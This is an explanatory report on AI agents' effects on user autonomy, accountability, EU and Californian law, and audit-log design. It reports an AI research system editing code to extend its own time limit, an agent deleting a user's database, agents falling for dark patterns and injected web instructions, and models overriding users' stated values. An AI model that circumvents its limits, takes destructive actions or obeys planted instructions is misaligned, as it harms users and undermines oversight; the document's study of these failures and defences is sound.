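On one influential account, autonomy comes from reflective endorsement. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be ruled by the craving. The second want is a second-order desire, a desire about another desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people act freely when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by and identify with it wholeheartedly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, 2003). The smoker who gives in to an unwelcome craving doesn't meet this condition. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but later writers adopted his view as a model of autonomy.

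Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, similarly argued that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them. He added that the process of identifying must itself meet certain conditions, and freedom from manipulation is an obvious candidate. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* shows why with the example of a woman who reflects on her submissive life and approves of it because her upbringing taught her that women should be subordinate to men. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires and instead required that they have the capacity to ask whether they do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

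Other philosophers also look at a person's circumstances. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises Joseph Raz's conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Marina Oshana and others go further, holding that people who form their plans under someone else's constraint are not autonomous, even if they freely chose that position. Critics reply that this would deny autonomy to anyone who willingly joins a strict religious order, whatever they think of their own life.

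Both accounts extend fairly naturally to software agents, although none of these philosophers had such agents in mind. On the first, the user's autonomy depends on whether they would stand behind the agent's choice after reflecting on it with the relevant facts. On the second, it depends on whether they had real alternatives and could still affect the outcome.

### Why delegation can leave autonomy intact

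An executive whose assistant manages their calendar makes fewer decisions about meetings but probably has more control over the working day. The executive can tell the assistant what matters and take back any decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* points out that even someone who follows another person's advice has first judged that they should follow it.

People also bind themselves in advance. A guest at a party might give a friend the car keys and say not to return them before morning. By midnight the guest has fewer options and may be angry about it, but the friend is carrying out the guest's own considered decision. This case is easy to explain on the endorsement account but harder on the options account, since the friend controls whether the guest can drive.

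Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, draw a similar line for AI assistants. They regard people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone need not do any of this. Nor does losing a skill, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, sailors who navigate by GPS may forget how to use the stars without becoming any less able to go where they want. (An overseer who can no longer recognise an agent's mistakes is in a worse position.)

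A good human assistant, however, has usually spent months learning the executive's preferences, such as a dislike of early flights, while an agent may have only one sentence of instructions. Models tend to fill the gaps with their own preferences, as the PriceBench experiments showed.

### How a delegated task drifts from what the user wanted

An agent turns a goal into a plan and then the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. Passi and Singh call the space between the request and the result the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its users could limit how long an experiment ran. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

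The system got around that instruction even though it was clear. When a goal is vague, an agent can obey every word and still do something the user would reject. "Find me a cheap flight to the wedding" doesn't specify how much discomfort or risk a lower price is worth. People weigh this trade-off differently, so the agent has to make a value judgement on the user's behalf. If it does so without telling the user, they don't get the chance to ask whether they agree, and Dworkin's later view requires the capacity to do so.

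An agent might instead infer the answer from the user's history and get it wrong. Someone who always buys the cheapest ticket for solo holidays may happily pay more to be sure of reaching a wedding. Third parties such as airlines and shops also have an interest in what the agent chooses, since they earn more from some choices than others. These problems may be minor if the user can reverse the result, but the user can't undo a non-refundable purchase or a sent email.

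Three invented cases show how the two accounts of autonomy come apart.

A traveller asks for a cheap flight to a friend's wedding. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket that costs $90 less than the direct flight and leaves 40 minutes to change planes. If the traveller finds out and doesn't mind, because they would have taken the same risk, they have little to complain about on the endorsement account. They still have a complaint on the options account, because they never got to choose between saving $90 and having a safer journey. A traveller who would never have risked missing the wedding has a complaint on both accounts. A short comparison before the purchase would have helped, showing the saving, the length of the connection, the arrival time of the next flight and the lack of a refund. Jang and Sundar recommend explaining planned steps before the agent carries them out, particularly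 when mistakes would have serious consequences.

Suppose a colleague has presented a user's work as his own, and she tells her agent to "reply to him and sort this out". The agent drafts a gracious email that congratulates him and suggests working together more closely, and she approves it because she is in a hurry. She could have rewritten the email or not sent it, so there is little wrong on the options account. But the email puts harmony above fairness and she does not, so on the endorsement account it isn't really her reply.

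She might still endorse a message she wouldn't have written herself, though. Someone who regrets their temper might stand behind a calm message more firmly than the angry one they would have typed. The agent can't tell whether this is true of the user unless it asks or states its assumption. A useful explanation would therefore include the assumption, which a list of the agent's steps would not reveal: "I assumed that staying on good terms matters more to you than getting credit, so I left out the complaint."

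A shopper asks an agent to buy bin bags. The shop's website lists a sponsored brand first, and a pre-ticked box at the checkout gives consent to share the customer's data. The agent buys the first brand and leaves the box ticked. This violates Raz's condition of independence, because a company with its own interests has influenced the choice. It also conflicts with the endorsement account, though less directly. The website influenced only the agent and did not manipulate the shopper's reflection, but the shopper has "agreed" to share data without considering it. The shopper needed to know that the listing was sponsored and that the box was ticked by default, but an agent can report this only if it detects the influence, which agents often fail to do.

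### When websites manipulate agents

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how agents and people respond to dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box or a false claim of scarcity.

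In the first phase, six agents attempted a task on each site. Four were general-purpose models connected to a browser. Three of these (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each fell for six of the 16 patterns. The fourth, GPT-4o, consented to personalised advertising because it misread a confusingly worded box as a condition of subscribing to a video creator. The other two were commercial products designed to operate a computer. Anthropic's fell for two patterns and stopped to ask the user on four sites, while OpenAI's Operator fell for none and stopped to ask on five.

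Agents that avoided a trap had rarely recognised it. No agent mentioned the manipulation in its reasoning on more than six sites, and most mentioned it on three or four. An agent that picks the first reasonably priced item, for example, will ignore a countdown clock without recognising it as manipulation. Agents also sometimes noticed a trap and still fell for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing information and left it ticked, with one reasoning that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed a duplicate item in the basket and went on to pay.

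These counts of awareness rely on the agents' reasoning text, which isn't always faithful, and in Operator's case on reasons the researchers requested after the task. All six agents are also well behind current ones, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's agents would fall for the same designs.

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording or skip the rest of it to show they disagreed with the agent. Letting it play counted as approval. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

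| Dark pattern | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 patterns | 90% | 98% |

Across all 16 patterns, people working alone avoided the pattern 72% of the time on average, and people supervising did so 85% of the time. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by their own figures it helped in ten, made no difference in four and led to worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so many of these differences amount to one or two people.

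The comparison also can't separate the benefit of supervision from the benefit of using Operator, which had avoided 11 of the traps without a supervisor. On the five sites where Operator had stopped to ask the user in the first phase (the first five rows of the table), supervisors avoided the trap only 54% of the time on average. If the recordings showed similar behaviour, Operator was fairly good at identifying which decisions belonged to the user, but users were not very good at making them. Handing back a decision formally restores the user's control, but that control is of little use to someone who can't see the trap.

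Supervisors sometimes escaped manipulation without detecting it because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This kept them safe but left the task unfinished.

Supervising the agent also left people less attentive to manipulation. They reported noticing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but the interviews suggest a reason for it. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 had to guess why it had made its choices.

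On the options account, this is a loss of autonomy even when the purchase is fine. The alternatives were still on the page, but the supervisor had stopped considering them. Participants seemed to sense this, since many were glad to let an agent fill in forms or search through settings but wanted to choose between products themselves. One suggested that the agent show its top three choices and let the user decide.

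### Whether assistants support their users' agency

A user might reasonably expect an assistant to ask when a request is unclear. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for this and five other behaviours they believe support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through action. They used 500 simulated requests for each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 model graded the replies by deducting points from a maximum of ten.

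For asking clarifying questions, the average score was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest at the time scored between 62% and 81%. Developers had made progress, but it may not carry over to agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but almost any addition to the request, even a word limit, lowered its score. An agent's prompt contains many such additions, including tool descriptions, standing instructions and earlier results. The researchers didn't see this sensitivity in other models and behaviours, so it may be specific to one model, but it is a good reason to test agents separately.

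Another part of the benchmark is closer to the problem of silent value judgements. Simulated users stated an odd value, such as a strong liking for palindromes, and faced a decision in which that value conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scored well if it respected the odd value and badly if it steered the user towards the ordinary benefit. Models scored 42.1% on average. Anthropic's models had the best results across the six behaviours but the worst on this one, at 25.1%. An agent with this tendency might save a traveller $90 by giving up something the traveller had said they cared about more.

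The grades depend on contestable ideas about what supports agency. When 468 people graded some of the replies, o3's scores matched their average moderately well (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), while each person's scores matched the average of the others less well (0.32). People evidently differ over what good support looks like. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

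Sharma and colleagues studied real use instead. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, gives the rates of severe potential as about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

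The category most relevant to agents is distorted actions, in which users leave value-laden decisions or messages largely to the assistant. Most commonly, the assistant wrote a complete script that the user appeared to adopt unchanged. Some people sent these messages to partners or relatives, then came back to the chatbot with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases resemble the tactful email example, and the endorsement account predicts this complaint. The classifier found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because many people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

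These users asked for scripts and Claude supplied them, so they had not been tricked into giving up their judgement. They also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below the average when there were signs that they had acted on the script or the moral verdict, but users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to approve. A thumbs-up is therefore poor evidence of reflective endorsement, for much the same reason that the woman's approval of her submissive life is. Developers who train models on such ratings could reward behaviour that users later regret.

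The study has weaknesses. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a "severe" rating could count as a match for a "moderate" one. The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

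The study also covers chatbot conversations, in which a person normally has to send the message. An agent with access to an email account can send it without them, which removes their last chance to reconsider. This could make regret more common, though no one has measured whether it does.

### When explanation and consultation become a burden

Questions about trivial details leave the user less time for decisions they care about. Jang and Sundar warn that too much explanation can overwhelm users and so weaken their oversight. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer a good guess to a question. If a user has deliberately chosen to let the agent use its own judgement, questioning them at every step fails to respect that choice.

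Jang and Sundar propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when. A frequent traveller could ask to hear only about changes that cost more than $50, while a nervous one could ask for the whole plan in advance. They cite an experiment in which people who could customise the tone and length of a chatbot's answers felt more in control. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because feeling in control of an answer's tone is different from controlling what an agent does.

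The proposal fits both accounts of autonomy, since the user endorses the arrangement and can change it. It works less well for choices the user doesn't know exist. The traveller with the $50 threshold would not be told about the 40-minute connection, because that choice saved money. Standing permission rules have the same weakness, since they also depend on what their author anticipated.

An agent therefore needs sensible defaults for what the user didn't foresee. Passi and Singh argue that designers should add friction at selected points, where a small divergence could otherwise become a serious failure. The three cases suggest adding friction before an action the user can't undo, when the agent has traded one of the user's values against another, and when someone else stands to gain from the choice. A user who finds these interruptions tiresome could still turn them off, knowing what they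 were giving up.

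## Who is accountable for what an agent does

An agent can spend money and delete files on someone's behalf, but it can't compensate anyone for its mistakes. A person or company has to answer for the harm, and usually several contributed to it. Some could easily have prevented the mistake, while others could not have foreseen it.

### Accountability, blame and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a manager or a journalist, and it doesn't need the power to punish. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad conduct and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. But consequences have to be possible, because otherwise the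 actor is only supplying information.

An agent can therefore explain its conduct without being accountable for it. Jason Lemkin could question Replit's agent about his deleted database, but his judgment had no consequences for the agent. Replit could be accountable because it could lose customers or money. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A company that published the log of every run would be transparent, but it would not be accountable if nobody could make it answer questions about those runs.

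*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates several meanings of "responsible" with the example of a scientist who works with toxins. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles and breaks a tube, killing her colleagues, she is causally responsible, but few people would blame her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that others can fairly blame or punish her. She also has role responsibility, the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Legal liability is separate from these, since a company may have to pay compensation even if it did nothing blameworthy.

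A forum often demands an account to find out who was responsible in these other senses. Someone may therefore have to answer for an agent's action and then turn out not to be at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly take the blame for certain things that machines do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument for this, which runs roughly as follows:

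1. It is only just to hold people responsible for an outcome if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual describes how the machine behaves, so an operator who follows it takes over control from the manufacturer. If a candle burns down a house, its owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
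3. The designer of a learning machine doesn't specify its behaviour line by line and often can't inspect what it has learned.
4. Once in use, the machine's behaviour depends increasingly on its surroundings, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
5. People often can't supervise it, because it acts too quickly or has information that they lack.
6. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

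Matthias adds that society won't give up such machines, because it needs them for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. In one of his examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

The model inside an agent usually doesn't learn during a run, so the point about learning from mistakes applies less directly to agents, but the rest fits them well. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users can't predict what an agent will do even though they wrote the prompt. The agent might make an error, for example, or follow instructions that a third party planted in a web page.

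*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the first premise. Suppose a driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver had no control over the car at that moment but is responsible for the injury because they knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, people who release or use an agent are responsible for harm it causes if they knew, or should have known, that it might cause that kind of harm.

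The disagreement is largely about whether statistics help to assign responsibility. Matthias argues in a footnote that they don't, because knowing how well 97% of lifts perform doesn't rule out errors. But the driver doesn't know whether a seizure will happen on this trip either, and the general risk seems to be enough to make the driver responsible. This reply is especially strong when applied to large developers. Suppose a company finds in testing that its agent exceeds its instructions in one run out of 500, then releases it to people who start a million runs a day. The company can't tell which users will have a problem, but it can expect about 2,000 such runs every day.

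The reply is weaker when applied to ordinary users. The chapter identifies the user as the most obvious culprit, citing a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. A commander has training and a staff to assess the risks. Someone who pays $20 a month for an agent may have read only a warning that it can make mistakes, not how often the agent deletes things or under what conditions. The chapter also acknowledges that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

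Even then, the victim can be compensated. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a legislature can make manufacturers pay for harm regardless of fault. In many cases, another difficulty is that too many people are at fault. The chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each was to blame.

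### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility, the blame may settle on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

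In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed the system held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to human error.

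Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to correct, because at very steep angles the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning then sounded again each time a pilot began lowering the nose. But under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had done so, which meant that officially only the pilot could have failed.

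Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they appear to have had a chance to stop it.

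An approval button gives users an appearance of control. In an invented case, an employee of a letting agency in Dublin asks an agent to send a plumber the access instructions for one flat. The instructions are in a folder called "Elm Court", along with the bank details of 200 tenants. The agent prepares a link that lets anyone open the whole folder, and displays the prompt "Share 'Elm Court' with the plumber?" The employee clicks "approve". The link spreads, and a stranger uses the bank details to steal €3,000 from a tenant.

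The record will show that the agent asked for approval and the employee gave it. By that standard the approval step worked, much as the autopilot did. But the screen didn't mention the other files or the open link, so the employee had little control over the part of the action that caused the harm. If the screen had read "Anyone with the link will be able to open 212 files, including bank details", an employee who approved the action would deserve a good share of the blame.

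### One action and five parties

The letting agency's employee is the last of five parties who contributed to the leak.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | From tests, that the model sometimes takes broader actions than the user asked for | Trained the model to choose the narrowest action, and published how often it failed | How it trained and tested the model |
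| Agent builder | That the approval screen showed a folder's name but not its contents or who could open it | Shown both, or blocked open links | Why the screen looked as it did, and what the agent did at each step |
| Tool provider (the file-storage company) | That its links were open to anyone by default | Restricted links to named people by default | What request it received, and when people opened the link |
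| Deployer (the letting agency) | Which folders contained bank details | Given the agent access to maintenance files only | Why it granted the access, and what training it gave |
| User (the employee) | The original request and the words on the screen | Refused, or opened the folder to check | What they thought they were approving |

None of these parties could see the whole problem. The model developer knew how the model tended to fail but had never seen the agency's files, and the agency didn't know the model's weaknesses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty with products that let businesses build their own agents. The company selling the product can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

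The agent builder and the letting agency probably deserve most of the blame here, because each knew about a specific danger it could easily have removed. The employee could have opened the folder, but an agent that makes people redo its work before every approval saves them little time. The model developer's share depends partly on what it told the builder about the model's failures.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the responsibility differently. It gives the agent (by which it means the software around the model) the ultimate responsibility for shielding users from harm and fixing any problems that affect third parties. But it gives the user the final responsibility for choosing to use the service, and argues that responsibility for safe use passes to the user once they agree to the terms. That may be reasonable for risks that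 the terms explain, but the employee wouldn't have learned from the terms what was in the folder, and the tenants never agreed to any terms.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents trigger one another's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility for what agents do is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. If the plumber's own agent had posted the link somewhere public, there would have been a second chain of companies and another user to consider.

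### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

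Four articles bear most directly on explanation and oversight.

| Article | What it requires | Why it fits agents badly |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | One run may leave records with several companies, and a list of events may omit the options that the agent passed over |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | An agent's "output" may be a payment or an email that has already gone |
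| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent overseers with real authority, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months | The agent builder may hold the logs, and may change the model without the deployer noticing |
| 86, right to an explanation | People whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A run consists of many small choices, and the deployer may not have made any of them |

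Article 14 comes close to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, and it mentions automation bias. Article 86 is unusual because it gives the right to an explanation to the affected person rather than the user. The Omnibus postponed the chapter containing the other three articles but not Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. People therefore probably can't use it before then.

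Most agents will probably fall outside these rules, since sharing a folder or booking a flight is not a high-risk use. The classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text). This definition works for a program sold to rank job applicants, but a general-purpose agent can both rank applicants and order printer paper, and its provider may have specified neither use.

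Under Article 25, a business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider and take on the provider's much heavier duties. A small firm might do this unknowingly by asking its agent to shortlist job candidates, and would then have to document a system it didn't build. The original provider must cooperate by supplying information, and the Omnibus added fines for failing to do so. This could help with the problem of split knowledge by giving the parties in the chain a reason to share what they know.

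The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A person whose agent manages their private email therefore has none of a deployer's duties. The exception spares consumers duties they couldn't realistically fulfil, but it leaves a third party whom the agent harms with no deployer to ask for an explanation.

The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers replace the models in their agents every few months, and it isn't clear whether that alone counts as a significant design change. The Omnibus lists "agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in its codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems.

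According to the law firm COBALT, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. For example, if an agent negotiates with a plumber by email, the plumber should be able to tell that it is an AI system.

### Who has to pay

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by them. For compensation, Europeans will often rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes, the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive also offers a practical answer to the problem of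 many hands. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules suit agents well because few victims could reconstruct an agent's run on their own. But a manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so disclosure helps claimants less if the manufacturer recorded little.

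The types of damage the directive covers fit agents less well. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A family could claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but Lemkin could not claim for his business database. The tenant could not claim for the stolen €3,000 either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are the losses that an agent with access to email and a bank card is most likely to cause. The tenant would do better to claim against the letting agency under data-protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place.

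It is also unclear when an agent is defective. A kettle that gives its owner an electric shock is clearly defective, but an agent that works properly in 9,999 runs and shares the wrong folder in the next might still be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide what error rate makes an agent defective.

California has dealt with the responsibility gap more directly. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability and leaves other defences intact, including the argument that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. If the leak had happened in California, the agent builder couldn't have blamed its agent, but it could still have blamed the employee who clicked "approve". Losing one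 defence may make defendants more likely to use such employees as a moral crumple zone by shifting the blame onto them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, although another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. When he tried to get the money back, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a remarkable submission and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

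The decision has received far more attention than its legal weight justifies, since the tribunal handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement a customer relied on. In the flight run, the agent's statements about the 15:40 were all true, and the customer's complaint would be about the flights the agent never priced. *Moffatt* offers little guidance on that kind of omission, or on who is responsible when a customer's own agent misreads an airline's page.

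### What developers disclose

A forum can judge a company's conduct only if it can find out about it. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information, as of the end of 2025, on 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 items on each agent, eight of which covered safety and its evaluation. Across the 30 agents, they found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety items (56%). The missing share was highest for agents that businesses build and deploy, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

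For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the letting agency's case, a report on the model alone wouldn't have covered the approval screen or the sharing tool. Three agents had documented third-party testing.

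More developers had documented the controls that users see. Twenty agents had a way to pause or stop them, but four had none documented even though they ran autonomously. Ten showed detailed records of their actions along with their reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. For many business products, it wasn't clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

Third parties would often struggle to learn that an agent was involved, and someone who can't tell whose agent damaged their website can't hold anyone to account for it. Twenty-one of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers on a home or local connection, which makes them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website owner could prove where they came from.

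These figures show only what developers had published, and some companies may do more than they disclose. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The data also predate Article 50's disclosure duty and the agents that spread during 2026, so the figures may be different today.

### When an explanation only shifts blame

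After the leak, the agent builder might tell the letting agency, "The agent requested permission to share the folder at 14:03, and your employee approved the request." This is true, and the log would confirm it, but it shifts the blame by leaving out what the screen showed, which the builder had decided. To give an accountable explanation, the builder would add that the screen omitted the folder's contents and the open link, and say why it was designed that way. The agency could then ask whether other customers had complained, and demand a change.

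Bovens's definition suggests that an explanation should come from a party that controlled the relevant part of the system, and go to someone who can question it and check it against evidence. The explanation should also be able to lead to consequences, such as compensation or a change to the product. An agent's own apology meets almost none of these conditions, and it may make the user feel that someone has already answered for the mistake.

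Companies can also use explanations to shift blame in advance. In Matthias's account, an operating manual makes the operator responsible because it lets them predict what the machine will do. A message shown before an approval can make the user responsible in the same way if it describes the consequences in terms the user understands. A long list of technical details does not help the user predict what the agent will do, but it gives the company evidence that it warned them. A court could tell the two apart by showing the same screen to people in similar jobs and asking them what would happen if they clicked "approve".

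## Audit logs and explanations built from them

A court can show an approval screen to other people only if someone recorded what was on it. In the letting agency's case, the agent builder is best placed to record the screen, but it also designed the screen and may be blamed for it. An audit log is a record that lets someone other than the agent later check what happened. Developers already keep execution traces for debugging, but the company that holds a trace can usually edit it, so the trace won't settle a dispute with that company.

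### What a log needs to contain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that stores eight kinds of information about each action. The last column shows each kind for the step that changed the booking in the flight run.

| Field | What it records | In the flight run |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | `commit_change` for the 15:40 |
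| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked the proposal, and their verdicts | "The customer must agree first": passed |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the text they saw | The customer's yes to the 15:40 for $60, bag included |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The request that went to the airline's system |
| Effects | What changed, or what error came back | A new booking and a $60 charge |
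| Context provenance | What the agent had read, and whether it was working on a live or a test system | The list of three flights and the quoted fee |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent's software and tools | The version of the agent and of each tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent passed on the task, and with what authority | None, since the customer asked directly |

Recording the model's proposed action separately from the command that ran helps locate a fault. If the model proposed sharing one file and the tool shared the whole folder, the tool was at fault. Recording the text of the approval screen is just as important, because it would show that the letting agency's employee never saw a warning about the open link.

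The list should also include the user's original request and the model's version and settings. A provider can replace a model without changing the agent's software, so a record of software versions alone wouldn't reveal the switch.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, the researchers looked for the rule that had checked a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. They had planted the incident and written the searches themselves, so a real investigator might gain less.

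Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning text because it varies between providers, raises privacy concerns, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log it. Auditors lose little proof without it, since reasoning text can misstate how the model reached its output, but they do lose a useful warning sign of misbehaviour.

### Why the recorder should be separate from the agent

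An agent that can write to its own log can also damage it, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection (text in a web page, file or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction). Designers can avoid this by sending every tool call through a gateway that the agent doesn't control. The gateway records the proposed call, carries it out and records the result. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system of this kind that keeps the log, the keys and the rules about what the agent may do off the agent's machine.

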